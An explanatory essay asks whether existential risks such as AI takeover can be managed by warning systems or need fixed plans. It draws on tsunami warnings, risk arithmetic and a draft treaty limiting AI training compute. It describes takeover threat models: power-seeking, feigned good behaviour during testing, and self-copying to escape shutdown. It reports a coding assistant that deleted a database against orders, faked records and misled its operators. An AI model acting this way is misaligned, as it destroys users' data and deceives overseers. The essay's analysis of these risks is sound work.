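# Can existential risks such as AI takeover be managed by warning systems, or do they need fixed plans of action?

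## What warning systems do, and what sets existential risks apart

A warning system detects signs of a coming danger and alerts people who can act while they still have the time and means to respond. Governments run such systems for tsunamis, storms, floods and disease outbreaks. Some researchers now propose one for artificial intelligence because they think AI might cause a catastrophe as bad as human extinction. Other writers doubt that watching for such a catastrophe is a sensible way to prevent it. They want governments to choose preventive measures in advance and start them without waiting for an alarm.

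### Existential risk and AI takeover

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) sorted dangers by how many people they affect and how badly they harm each one. A stolen car harms one person, who can recover. Genocide is terminal for one people. An existential risk is both global and terminal, because it threatens human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.

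For Bostrom, the harm must be permanent. He excludes a conventional world war, and even a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade, because humanity could eventually recover from either. He also counts a danger as a risk if there is some chance of it given what people know at the time. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but the test was still an existential risk by Bostrom's definition.

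AI takeover means AI systems gaining control over humanity's future against human wishes, in a way people cannot reverse. The usual account begins with developers who train a system to pursue goals but cannot fully predict or control what the training produces, and the system ends up "misaligned", with goals they did not intend. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off, so a system that plans well enough will tend to seek both. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, call this tendency power-seeking. Such a system might also behave well throughout training and testing, since open misbehaviour would lead its developers to correct it. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the time anyone discovered the pretence, the system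 could have made many copies of itself and compromised the systems designed to shut it down.

Official documents more often use the term "loss of control", which is broader than "AI takeover". *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that disruption from AI can make people lose control of things they care about, such as a reliable food supply, even if no AI gains control of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence, names three conditions for the severe cases. An AI system must have the ability to undermine human control, have a propensity to do so, and be deployed where it has the opportunity.

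Experts disagree about how likely this is. Some of those whose views the report surveys find extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 experimental studies of eight relevant properties, including strategic deception and the ability to self-replicate, and concluded that loss of control is "weakly plausible". This grade reflects the strength of the evidence, not the probability of losing control. It is also based on systems available up to mid-2025, and frontier models (the most capable at a given time) have advanced considerably since.

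### The four functions of a warning system

The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction's standard definition of an early warning system lists four functions: knowledge of the risk, monitoring and forecasting, communication of the warning, and the capacity to respond to it. If any one of these fails, the whole system can fail. The World Meteorological Organization uses the same list and adds that a system is effective only when people act on its warnings.

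Tsunamis show what each function involves. Knowledge of the risk means knowing which coasts a wave could reach, how far inland the water would run, and who lives there. Estimates of the risk can be too low. Large undersea earthquakes cause about 80 percent of tsunamis, according to UNESCO-IOC's *Research, Development and Implementation Plan for the Ocean Decade Tsunami Programme* (2023), and after the disasters of 2004, 2010 and 2011 scientists had to raise their estimates of the largest earthquake to expect from many of the world's fault zones.

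Monitoring works because seismic waves travel 10 to 50 times faster than the tsunami (US National Research Council, *Tsunami Detection and Forecasting*, 2011), so seismometers give the first sign. The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center takes about ten minutes to work out where a significant earthquake struck, how large it was, and whether it could have raised a wave. Nobody knows whether it did until readings come in from pressure gauges on the deep ocean floor. Those readings are then used to forecast which coasts the wave will hit and how hard.

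Next, each country has to decide for itself whether to issue a warning, and then get it to the people at risk. UNESCO-IOC wants national centres to have at least three separate channels for passing warnings on, and says warnings often contain too much science and too little about what to do. The last step is response, which depends on evacuation maps, signs and drills that a town must have in place long before the earthquake. The National Academies note that a wave can reach the nearest coasts within minutes, which leaves little time for any official message. People there have to recognise the shaking itself as the warning.

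Many of these warning systems exist because earlier tsunamis killed people. Tsunamis in 1946 and 1960 led to the Pacific system. The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed an estimated 230,000 people in 14 countries, led governments to build and strengthen systems in the Indian Ocean, the Caribbean and the Mediterranean. Societies have usually learned to manage hazards through this kind of trial and error, but Bostrom argues that existential risks do not allow it.

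### Lead time, misses and false alarms

Lead time is the time between a usable warning and the moment after which no available action can prevent the harm. For tsunamis, it ranges from zero to many hours. Whether it is long enough depends on how long the response takes. Twenty minutes is ample for a healthy adult who lives near a hill, but far too short for a hospital that needs half a day to move its patients. UNESCO-IOC reports that emergency managers regard even three hours as short for evacuating a coast.

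A warning system can miss a danger, or it can raise a false alarm when there is no danger. Chile came close to a complete miss on February 27, 2010, when the government withdrew its tsunami warning after a magnitude 8.8 earthquake but before the largest waves came ashore. Part of the reason was confusion between the point where the fault began to break, which was near the coast, and the whole rupture, which reached far out under deep water. Hawaii had a false alarm in 1986 and spent $40 million on a needless evacuation, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA).

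With a given set of instruments, a tsunami warning centre can't reduce missed waves without increasing false alarms. It has to decide how strong an imperfect signal must be before it sounds the sirens. If the threshold is low, the centre will catch nearly every destructive wave but also evacuate beaches for many harmless ones. Raising the threshold avoids those evacuations, but the centre will then miss some destructive waves.

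The right threshold for an alarm depends on the costs of a false alarm and a missed wave. Suppose an evacuation costs C, the loss it would avert if a wave came is L, and the probability of a destructive wave is p. Evacuating is worthwhile when p × L is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/L. If C is $40 million and L is, purely for illustration, $4 billion, the sirens should sound at a one percent chance. Ninety-nine in a hundred alarms sounded at exactly that probability will be false, but the policy will still be correct. The threshold falls as L grows, and for human extinction it is close to zero unless the response is itself enormously costly.

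The formula doesn't account for how people's memory of one alarm affects their response to the next. UNESCO-IOC warns that false alarms can cause panic and accidental deaths, and can also lead communities to respond wrongly to real tsunamis afterwards. A false alarm may therefore make a later correct warning little more useful than no warning.

Only better information can reduce both errors at once. In November 2003 an earthquake of magnitude 7.7 struck the Aleutian Islands, and officials cancelled a tsunami warning after ocean buoys showed that the waves would not be destructive. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported that Hawaii avoided an evacuation and, by the state's estimate, $68 million in lost productivity. But collecting information takes time, which shortens the lead time. The fault behind the 2004 tsunami took nearly eight minutes to finish breaking. Warning centres try to produce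 a first estimate of magnitude within five minutes of the first measurements, so their first estimate for an earthquake like that one is bound to be too low.

Good forecasting does not guarantee a proportionate alarm either. In 2025, forecasters correctly predicted very modest waves for Hawaii, but sirens still sounded every hour across all of Oʻahu, according to Civil Beat (2025). The problem was how officials communicated the forecast.

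### Warning shots, thresholds and plans

The most direct attempt to apply such warning systems to AI comes from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) borrows a method that intelligence agencies developed in the Cold War to anticipate missile launches and troop build-ups. It lists seven indicators, such as deception and resistance to shutdown, and defines a scale of warning levels. At level 0, nobody has observed any of these behaviours. At level 1 they appear only in research settings, at level 3 in repeated incidents across different products, and at level 5 control has fundamentally failed and corrective measures no longer work.

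Discussions of such proposals use several terms that are easy to run together.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Warning system | An arrangement that detects signs of a coming danger, tells those who can act, and leaves them time and means to respond | The seismometers, ocean gauges, sirens and evacuation routes around the Pacific |
| Warning shot | A harmful or alarming event, short of the catastrophe, that could move people to prevent it | An AI coding assistant deletes a company's live database and fabricates records that hide the loss |
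| Threshold, or tripwire | A measured level at which a stated response is due | A model passes a test of copying itself to outside computers, and its developer has named that result as grounds for halting release |
| Fixed plan | A set of preventive actions that people decide in advance and carry out without waiting for a further sign of danger | Governments cap the computing power behind new AI models from a set date, whatever the tests show |
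| Adaptive plan | A plan that names in advance which signs will cause it to change, and to what | The same cap, with a rule that it tightens if models pass certain tests and loosens if certain safeguards prove reliable |
| Resilience | The capacity to survive and recover from a disaster that nobody prevented | Food stores and hospitals on high ground |

The coding assistant is a real case from 2025. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues record that it acted during a freeze on all changes, against repeated instructions, then created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely told its operators that they could not restore the data. Whether it counts as a warning shot depends partly on how people interpret it. Warning shots are unplanned and don't specify a response, whereas people choose a threshold and the response to it in advance. A promise by a developer or government to take that response is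 an if-then commitment.

The levels on the institute's scale describe how bad things have become. They are not yet thresholds in this sense, because no one has attached responses to them. The institute has left concrete countermeasures to later publications.

Fixed plans can include monitoring. For example, a cap on computing power would need inspectors. The plan is still fixed because prevention starts without waiting for further signs of danger, even if monitoring follows.

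### The point of no return

The point of no return is the moment after which no available action can prevent the catastrophe. It can come well before any visible harm. For a swimmer who needs fifteen minutes to reach high ground, it comes fifteen minutes before the wave lands, when the sea may still look calm. For an approaching asteroid, it is the last day a rocket could launch in time to divert the asteroid, which may be years before impact.

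For AI, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that the date that matters is when people lose the ability to reduce the risk significantly. He gives three examples, and in each, people would still appear to be in charge. In the first, a developer still has a superhuman system safely contained, but nobody knows how to align it, rivals are about to build and release their own, and there is no time to persuade them of the danger. In the second, much weaker systems have spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down. In the third, AI is good at little besides persuasion, but it has damaged public reasoning so badly that no government or AI project will take the risk seriously.

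Kokotajlo allows that influence over the future might decline gradually over several years rather than disappear in one day. In that case, the point of no return refers to a period, and lead time is harder to measure because there is no exact date to count back from. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do mark a threshold on their scale, beyond which people cannot return a system to a safe state without destructive measures. They also caution that the systems may already be widely used by level 4, one step below the top.

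The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this situation an "evidence dilemma". Governments may adopt useless or even harmful policies if they act on limited evidence, but they may leave society exposed if they wait for better evidence. People may be able to manage existential risks such as AI takeover by watching for warning signs and responding to them, or they may need fixed plans that start without a sign. Which is true depends on whether a usable sign would come early enough for people to respond before the point of no return, and whether those who received it would act on it. It also depends on how much harm a fixed plan would do if it turned out to be wrong, since such a plan commits people before they have the evidence.

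## The argument that warnings cannot be enough

Writers who want prevention to begin without an alarm mostly accept that warning systems work for tsunamis. Their claim is that existential risks lack some of the things that make warnings useful. None of them sets out the whole case in order, but put together it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People learn to manage most dangers by living through them. Nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe that way, because afterwards nobody is in a position to do better.
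2. Some existential risks give no measurable sign beforehand.
3. When a risk does give signs, people may still do too little about them.
4. A small risk of ruin becomes a large one if people keep running it, and no benefit can make up for ruin.
5. Therefore people have to choose preventive measures in advance and start them without waiting for a sign.

The conclusion goes further than the premises can carry it, but part of it holds up.

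### Learning from error

Bostrom argued in 2002 that trial and error can't work for existential risks. He therefore called the reactive approach that people take to epidemics or car accidents (see what happens, limit the damage, learn from it) "unworkable" for these risks. He called for foresight about new kinds of threat and a willingness to act on it despite the moral and economic costs.

Bostrom imagines that a leading laboratory has just built an assembler, a machine that can make almost any structure atom by atom. Other laboratories are close behind, and designs for self-replicating robots that could destroy the biosphere are perhaps already on the internet. With an assembler, such a robot would be much easier to build than any defence against it. Bostrom concludes that governments would have to stop the technology from spreading until defences were ready, and that they should use force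 against a country that refused to cooperate if all persuasion failed. He expects democracies to find this difficult before any visible demonstration of the danger, but says they can't wait for one because it "might itself be the end".

The governments in this example, though, know that the assembler exists, what it could build and roughly how far behind the rivals are. They know this because somebody was watching, and the regulation Bostrom wants would include a thorough monitoring programme. They lack only a harm to point to. Later in the same paper, he recommends more money for mapping near-Earth asteroids and monitoring epidemics. So his premise rules out learning from the catastrophe itself, but not from what comes before it, such as a moving dot on a telescope image or a new ability in a machine.

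*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) gives a reason to distrust precursors too. Past cases are a good guide to the worst case in some domains but not in others. No human being weighs as much as ten average adults, so a statistician who has weighed a few hundred people won't be greatly surprised by the next one. But one person can own more than the poorest two billion people combined, and a sample that leaves that person out will badly underestimate total wealth. Taleb and colleagues call distributions like this "fat-tailed", and they think the tightly connected systems that people build tend to produce them. Their example is the financial crash of 2008. Data from the 1980s onward looked so stable that the period became known as the "great moderation", and people who relied on that data were misled. Taleb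 and colleagues argue that when the possible harm is ruin, evidence of it will by definition come too late.

This is a good objection to counting past disasters, which can't reveal the first disaster of its kind, but it is weaker against other kinds of monitoring. Taleb and colleagues themselves trace the 2008 crash to banks and other firms becoming more dependent on one another, which an observer could in principle have measured beforehand. They also say that analysts can tell whether a danger is likely to spread globally by studying how the parts of a system connect. These connections are also a kind of warning sign, because they concern the causes of a disaster and can be observed before it happens.

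### Which risks give signs

Not all dangers have usable precursors. Noah Scales, a geophysics and mathematics graduate, tried to sort existential risks on this basis in a short July 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in how to do the most good. For each risk, Scales asked whether scientists understand its causes well enough to predict it, and whether it has a "predictive indicator", meaning something people can measure that gives months or years of warning before events that would kill a large share of humanity.

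| | Has predictive indicators | Has none |
|---|---|---|
| Well studied | Self-amplifying climate change; an animal epidemic that spreads to humans; a nuclear war that people decide to start | No examples given |
| Not well studied | Large losses of insect or plankton species; a solar flare that disables automated systems | A superintelligence that escapes its developer; the release of a self-replicating nanoweapon |

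Some of these placements are doubtful. A solar flare does not give months of warning, and several of the listed disasters would probably fall short of Bostrom's definition, since humanity might recover from them. Scales gives no argument for the entry on superintelligence, and qualifies it by noting that intelligence agencies can see leading indicators of work on advanced AI, if they know how to interpret what they have. This is a large qualification, because there may be plenty of signs that companies are approaching a dangerous ability, even if there is none that a particular system is about to escape. The list does not settle the separate dispute over whether a superintelligence would give any warning shot.

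Scales has a better point about climate change. Scientists have studied it for decades, they monitor good indicators, and the UN's climate panel has proposed plans that Scales considers feasible. Governments have still not carried out those plans, and Scales does not think a lack of information is the reason. Scales also does not want to rely on a disaster as a warning. A heat wave terrible enough to make people act would kill enormous numbers of people, and it might also set off a migration crisis, several wars and a famine, weakening the governments that would have to prevent the next disaster.

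However, the climate example is an awkward argument for fixed plans. According to Scales, the world had both indicators and plans, but governments failed to carry out the plans. If this failure is a reason not to rely on warnings, it is about as strong a reason not to rely on plans. Scales advises using both, first finding and monitoring indicators, then making a plan to prevent the danger.

### Small risks that add up

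Another reason Taleb and colleagues give for treating some dangers differently is that certain losses, which they call ruin, are final. A gambler who loses everything can't keep playing to win it back. Someone who takes a one-in-ten-thousand chance of ruin will very probably be fine, and may then reasonably think that taking it once more is fine too. But if they keep taking it, the probability that they will eventually be ruined approaches certainty.

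If the chance of catastrophe each year is p, the chance of avoiding it for n years is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance of suffering it at some point in those years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Risk per year | Risk over a century |
|---|---|
| 1% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 0.01% | 1% |

A one percent yearly risk of catastrophe may look tolerable, but over a century it makes catastrophe more likely than not. Keeping the century's risk to one percent requires a yearly risk of about 0.01 percent, or one in ten thousand. Bostrom (2013) reported in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* that people who had examined the question typically put total existential risk for this century at 10 to 20 percent, though with a great deal of subjective judgement. Spread evenly, that is about 0.1 to 0.2 percent a year, ten to twenty times the 0.01 percent limit.

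These figures assume that the yearly risk stays the same and that each year's outcome is independent of the others. Neither assumption has to be true. If the risk is one percent in the first year and then falls by a tenth every year, the total risk over all future time is only about 9.5 percent. Ruin is certain only if people keep running the risk without reducing it fast enough, and a warning system could help them reduce it.

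Dice rolls may also be the wrong model for the risk. Suppose people think a danger is equally likely to carry a 2 percent risk every year or no risk. The risk in the first year is still 1 percent, but the risk over the century is 43 percent rather than 63, and each safe year is slight evidence that the danger was never real. AI takeover seems closer to this case, because much of the disagreement is about whether AI systems will ever have both the abilities and the goals that takeover requires.

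Taleb and colleagues reject the argument that people can ignore a risk of ruin because it hasn't ruined them yet. They are right about technologies that nobody has lived with before. But they rely on past survival themselves when they discuss natural hazards, arguing that these risks are practically zero because the Earth has come through three billion years of natural variation. Bostrom is more careful, noting that even if natural disasters had sterilised most planets like Earth, anyone asking the question would still be on a planet that had escaped.

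Taleb and colleagues also make a more radical claim about ruin. Because extinction is permanent, they treat its harm as infinite. An infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so no finite benefit could outweigh it. They conclude that cost-benefit analysis no longer applies.

But every course of action leaves some chance of extinction, including doing nothing and any prevention plan. If extinction is treated as an infinite loss, the expected loss is infinite in every case, and the calculation can't rank a one-in-a-million chance of extinction as better than a one-in-two chance. To choose between them, people have to compare the probabilities.

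The case for precaution doesn't depend on infinite losses. Under the rule for evacuating a coast, a very small probability is already enough reason to act when the possible loss is very large. Taleb and colleagues also want to apply their principle more narrowly than their mathematics suggests, only where harm could spread globally and irreversibly. They would therefore severely restrict genetically modified crops but not apply the same rule to nuclear energy, whose harms they consider more limited. Many people would classify those two technologies differently, and the mathematics of ruin can't resolve that disagreement.

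### What "must never occur" can mean

Nobody can reduce the probability of an existential catastrophe to zero, so the common demand that one must never occur cannot literally be met. Bostrom gives the example of a change in the vacuum of space that might have begun in a remote galaxy a billion years ago and could reach Earth at any moment. He uses it to argue against maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst outcome. Since the worst outcome is extinction whatever people do, maximin would have them choose whatever is most enjoyable if extinction is imminent.

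His alternative, a rule of thumb he calls "maxipok", is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential disaster. This is sensible guidance to reduce risk, but it has no stopping point, since people could nearly always reduce the risk a little further by giving up something else. A government that has to decide whether a plan is good enough needs a stated limit on the risk, such as one percent per century.

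Even that tolerance, a yearly 0.01 percent chance that everyone dies, amounts to an expected 800,000 deaths a year in a population of about eight billion. Hardly any government would knowingly accept that from an industry. But a much stricter tolerance might be impossible to meet, and many people would object to what it required them to give up. The phrase "must never occur" makes it sound as though no one has to choose between these options.

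Stating a risk tolerance creates another problem, because someone then has to estimate whether the risk is within it. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* accepts that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late, but argues against basing policy on the existing probability estimates. It notes that governments have to set priorities and, for example, don't put much effort into preparing for an alien invasion.

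Bostrom argues that reassuring estimates deserve particular suspicion, because when an analysis finds that a disaster is extremely unlikely, the chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake can easily be larger than the risk it reports. Suppose analysts calculate that AI poses a yearly risk of 0.001 percent, well below a tolerance of 0.01 percent. Suppose there is also a one percent chance that they have missed something crucial, in which case the real risk is five percent. The overall risk is then about 0.05 percent, five times the tolerance, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the analysts are wrong. For a technology as new as advanced AI, a one percent chance of a crucial mistake seems too low.

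Scales would plan without probability estimates. In a discussion of a later post, from October 2022, Scales held that the difference between a 1 percent and a 10 percent chance of extinction doesn't matter for planning against it. This is plausible if planning means working out which steps lead to the catastrophe and how to avoid them, but not if it includes deciding whether to carry out the plan, because measures that are justified at 10 percent may not be justified at 1 percent.

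Taleb and colleagues address the difficulty by putting the burden of proof on whoever proposes the dangerous activity. Developers would have to show with near-certainty that a system was safe. This helps when evidence is scarce, because a lack of evidence then counts against going ahead. However, someone still has to decide how much uncertainty to tolerate.

### Four links in a warning

A warning prevents a catastrophe only if four steps succeed. A sign has to appear before the point of no return, somebody has to detect it, those with the power to respond have to believe it and act, and their action has to work. If each step has a 90 percent chance of succeeding, given that the earlier ones did, all four have about a 66 percent chance (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), so a system whose parts all look reliable would still fail about one time in three.

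That would be a good result for most hazards, since a flood warning that saves two towns out of three is well worth having. But for a danger that starts at one percent a year, it would cut the yearly risk to 0.34 percent, which still adds up to 29 percent over a century. Reducing the risk to one percent per century by warnings alone would require the chain to succeed 99 percent of the time, and each link about 99.75 percent. It is hard to think of a public institution that responds to new information that reliably.

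Extra monitoring helps less than one might expect, because every warning goes to the same governments, which have to believe it and then use the same countermeasures. Suppose a second, independent source of signs has its own, equally good observers. If the two chains were entirely separate, each with a 66 percent chance of success, at least one would succeed 88 percent of the time. Because they share the last two links, the second source raises the chance of success only from 66 to 78 percent, and no number of additional sources could raise it above 81 percent.

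The 90 percent figure is only illustrative, and many people who have thought about AI warnings would put some of the links much lower. Nate Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, pointed to COVID-19 as a warning about worse pandemics that governments had not used well. One forecaster replied with quick guesses about AI, assuming a world heading for disaster by default. The forecaster gave a 75 percent chance of at least one warning shot, a 50 percent chance that people worried about AI would have a good plan ready, a 35 percent chance that they would have enough influence to get it carried out, and a 5 percent chance that the plan would then make the difference. Multiplied together, these come to 0.66 percent.

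These numbers are very rough, but the forecaster would give only a 5 percent chance of success even if the warning, the plan and the influence were all certain. The main reason is doubt about whether anyone has a plan that would work, and an earlier or clearer warning would do little to reduce that doubt.

People can also become less likely to believe warnings after false alarms. Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* gives the example of a doctor whose patient wants to take 100 milligrams of an experimental drug. The doctor advises against it because nobody knows whether the dose is safe, but the patient takes it anyway and is fine. The same thing can then happen at each higher dose. A cautious person who doesn't know where the danger begins has to warn before reaching it, and so will be wrong several times before being right, by which time the patient may have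 stopped listening.

### A plan is also a chain

The same arithmetic applies to fixed plans. Planners have to identify the right danger, governments have to adopt the plan in time, companies and other countries have to comply, and the measures have to prevent the catastrophe. If each step has a 90 percent chance of success, the plan's chance of working is again about 66 percent. That figure doesn't account for the harm a mistaken plan would do.

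Identifying the right danger may be harder than it sounds. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom listed possible causes of sudden extinction roughly in order of probability, as a basis for discussion. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first. Badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, after nuclear war and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that gets shut down. He also favored reaching superintelligence early, because it could help reduce other risks, especially those from nanotechnology. In the 24 years since, nobody has built the kind of nanotechnology he feared. Governments that had turned his list into a fixed plan might have spent those years policing nanotechnology while encouraging AI developers to hurry. This could have happened even though Bostrom was one of the most careful people writing about the subject and had considered the danger from AI.

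Plans are hard to adopt for a different reason. A fixed plan removes two of the steps in a warning, the sign and its detection. But signs are a large part of what persuades people to accept sacrifices, so it is harder to get anyone to act without one. Bostrom likewise predicted that democracies would struggle to act before the danger had been demonstrated.

Defenders of fixed plans can answer that this exchange is worthwhile because people can improve institutions. They can negotiate a treaty early, test the inspectors and repair whatever fails. But preparation cannot make warning signs appear in time if the danger wasn't going to produce them. When it is seriously doubtful that a sign would appear, a measure that doesn't need one has an advantage, even if governments are slow to adopt it.

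Some defenders say that the signs have already come. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* describes a proposal by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research group, and others to immediately stop advancing the frontier of general AI. It describes the existing arguments as strong and notes that many other people are waiting for more evidence. According to *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, people around 2010 argued that the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. AI systems have since done both, mostly in contrived laboratory settings, and the response has been "a collective shrug". Unlike those who argue that there will be no chance to learn, defenders who make this argument accept that precursors exist and that people can learn from them. They say the failure is in the response. Critics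 can reply that people shrugged because the evidence was weak, which is a dispute about what the experiments show.

The objections do not refute the argument that some measures take too long to begin after a warning. If a measure takes ten years to put in place and the best available sign would come two years before the point of no return, work on it has to begin at least eight years before the sign, however good the monitoring is. For AI, the slowest measures are likely to be those that need many governments to agree. Bostrom described consensus among the world's states as time-consuming, difficult and in many instances impossible.

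## What a prevention plan would have to contain

A fixed plan to prevent AI takeover has to settle in advance which projects companies must cancel and which buildings inspectors must visit, because the case for a fixed plan is that people may have no time to decide these things later. Even if every government agreed that nobody may build an AI able to take over the world, nothing would have to change until those details were settled.

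### From an aim to a plan

Planners have to name both the outcome they forbid and an earlier step they will block, because a ban on the catastrophe alone could not be enforced in time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) defines artificial superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not apply that definition, because only the disaster itself would show conclusively that an AI met it. The draft treaty therefore prohibits training any AI with more than a set amount of computation, which inspectors can check before the AI exists. Any such step is a proxy for the real danger, and blocking it works best if every route to the catastrophe passes through it well before the point of no return and outsiders can see it happen.

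A prevention plan has to bind everyone who could cause the catastrophe. If a dozen countries could each cause it alone, a plan that binds eleven of them leaves the twelfth free to do so. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused AI development by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

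A prevention plan also has to give someone the authority to block large AI training runs. American slaughterhouses may not operate unless a federal inspector is on site, so the inspector can stop production without proving that the meat is bad. An AI regulator could work the same way, with no large run starting until inspectors approve it. If the regulator first had to prove that a particular run was dangerous, the plan would again depend on warning signs.

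An order to stop is useless if nobody can carry it out. For AI, governments would need to know where the large computing clusters are, be able to switch them off, and have laws that let them do so. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, ask whether a US president could halt AI development tomorrow, and leave the question open.

States that comply will also want to know that their rivals do. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites to check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. But detecting a violation achieves little unless the violator faces consequences, which for AI might range from trade sanctions to an air strike on a data centre.

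A plan also needs conditions for ending or loosening it. A 20-year ban on superintelligence would expire whether or not anyone had learned to build it safely. A ban that lasts until experts agree superintelligence is safe to build may never end, and people who want it to end will argue about who counts as an expert.

Finally, a plan needs a backup in case it fails. *Approaches to the Prevention of Global Catastrophic Risks* (Turchin, 2018) gives the example of nuclear war. If a country cannot prevent the war, a missile shield may stop some warheads, and if the shield fails, people in shelters may survive.

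### Turchin's Plans A, B and C

Alexey Turchin, who writes about extinction risks and life extension, applies this scheme to every threat to humanity at once. Plan A is to prevent the catastrophe, and Plan B is to survive it in bunkers, on islands, in old nuclear submarines or eventually in space. Plan C, in case nobody survives, is to leave records, perhaps on the Moon, for whatever civilisation comes next. In *Roadmap* in 2015, Turchin offered $50 for each way of preventing human extinction that was not already on his list. The later version covers about 100 ideas, including 21 he added after asking the public.

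Turchin wants people to prepare all the plans at once but carry them out in order. Plan A comes first because it acts closest to the cause, so if it fails people can still try Plan B. Preparation can't wait until Plan A fails, because refuges are slow to build. He and a colleague estimated that submarine refuges would take 5 to 30 years to prepare, depending on how elaborate they were.

Turchin guesses that some version of Plan A would have a 10 percent chance of preventing a catastrophe that was otherwise certain, and he gives Plan B 1 percent and Plan C less than 0.01 percent. If Plans A and B succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.90 × 0.99), or 10.9 percent, so Plan B adds less than one percentage point. Plan B may still be worth having because some refuges are cheap and create few new dangers. It is probably worth less for AI takeover than for most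 threats because, as Turchin points out, a space colony offers very little protection from an AI that can travel along communication links.

The scheme works better as a map of the options than as a plan. All his versions of Plan A end in a global system of surveillance and control that relies on some form of AI, and he acknowledges that it is circular to use the main danger as the main defence. He also admits that the plan "has no agent", since it describes what humanity as a whole could do and humanity is not united. People are supposed to turn to Plan B when Plan A appears to be failing, but he gives no test for that. With AI, the failure might become apparent only after the point of no return. Even an ordered series of fixed plans needs a warning system so that people know when to move from one to the next.

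### An off switch for AI

Barnett and Scher, who work at MIRI, propose that governments build an "Off Switch" for AI. It would give a legitimate authority the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development and deployment everywhere, for decades if necessary. They call such a stop a "Halt" and think one will be needed, but they recognise that most of the world does not yet agree, so they mainly ask that humanity preserve the option.

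This divides a fixed plan into two decisions. Governments would build the switch without waiting for a sign of danger, but they could wait for one before pressing it. People who trust warnings therefore have nearly as much reason to build it as people who don't, because a warning is useless without a way to respond. They might still object to the cost, or fear that someone would abuse the switch.

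The Halt would have up to three stages. If an emergency triggered it, such as an AI copying itself out of its developer's control, governments would first deal with the emergency. They would then pause frontier development for months or years while they built a more durable arrangement, and finally move to a long moratorium. The United States might pause alone at first, if it were far enough ahead, and use its lead to negotiate with China.

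Much of this is still a research agenda of about 400 questions, including how to design the switch in detail. Barnett and Scher also ask who should control it, which evidence should justify pressing it, and how to balance false alarms against misses. They don't yet know how to secure it against hackers, would-be dictators or a misaligned AI. In their own comparison with three other strategies, they rate Off Switch and Halt as low-risk for loss of control, misuse and war, but medium-risk for locking the world into a bad regime.

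### The draft agreement

In November 2025, four MIRI researchers including Barnett and Scher answered many of these questions in a draft treaty. Its main limits are on the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI and the number of chips available to perform them. The unit for chips is the H100, an Nvidia processor designed for AI.

| What the draft limits | Level | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
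| Training a new model: prohibited | Above 10²⁴ operations | Less than a tenth of the computation used for GPT-4 |
| Further training of a model made before the agreement: prohibited | Above 10²³ operations | A tenth of the limit for new models |
| Training: allowed only with approval and monitoring | Above 10²² operations | About a week's work for 16 H100s |
| Chip clusters: allowed only at declared, monitored sites | Above the equivalent of 16 H100s | About $500,000 of chips in 2025 |

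Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what an AI can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it, so they limit computation, which inspectors can measure. They set the limit low to leave a margin for error. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025, used about three times the permitted amount.

The limit on chips reinforces the limit on training. The largest cluster that needs no monitoring is 16 H100s. By their calculation, it would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations, the level at which training requires approval, and two years to perform 10²⁴, the level at which training is prohibited.

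Better training methods would undo this. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in the computation needed to train an AI of a given ability. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 1.2 × 10²² in four years, and the same 16 chips could complete the training in nine days. The draft therefore also prohibits or controls research on more efficient training methods and better AI chips.

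This research ban is the hardest part to check. Scher and colleagues would use interviews, whistleblowers and auditors placed inside high-risk organisations. They take some comfort from their estimate that only around 5,000 researchers in the leading AI companies are involved. But they concede that a different approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers.

An Executive Council would hold authority. Its first members would be the United States and China, and it could act only when both agreed. A technical body would run the inspections. Any training above 10²² operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. The head of the technical body could change the limits immediately in an urgent case, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

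Governments would have to find the chips before any of this could work. The draft gives them 120 days to register every cluster above the limit and gather the chips into monitored sites, but the forecast in its appendix is that registering clusters of 16 to 100 H100s will take up to two years. Smugglers may already have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, which would make it hard to assemble complete sales records.

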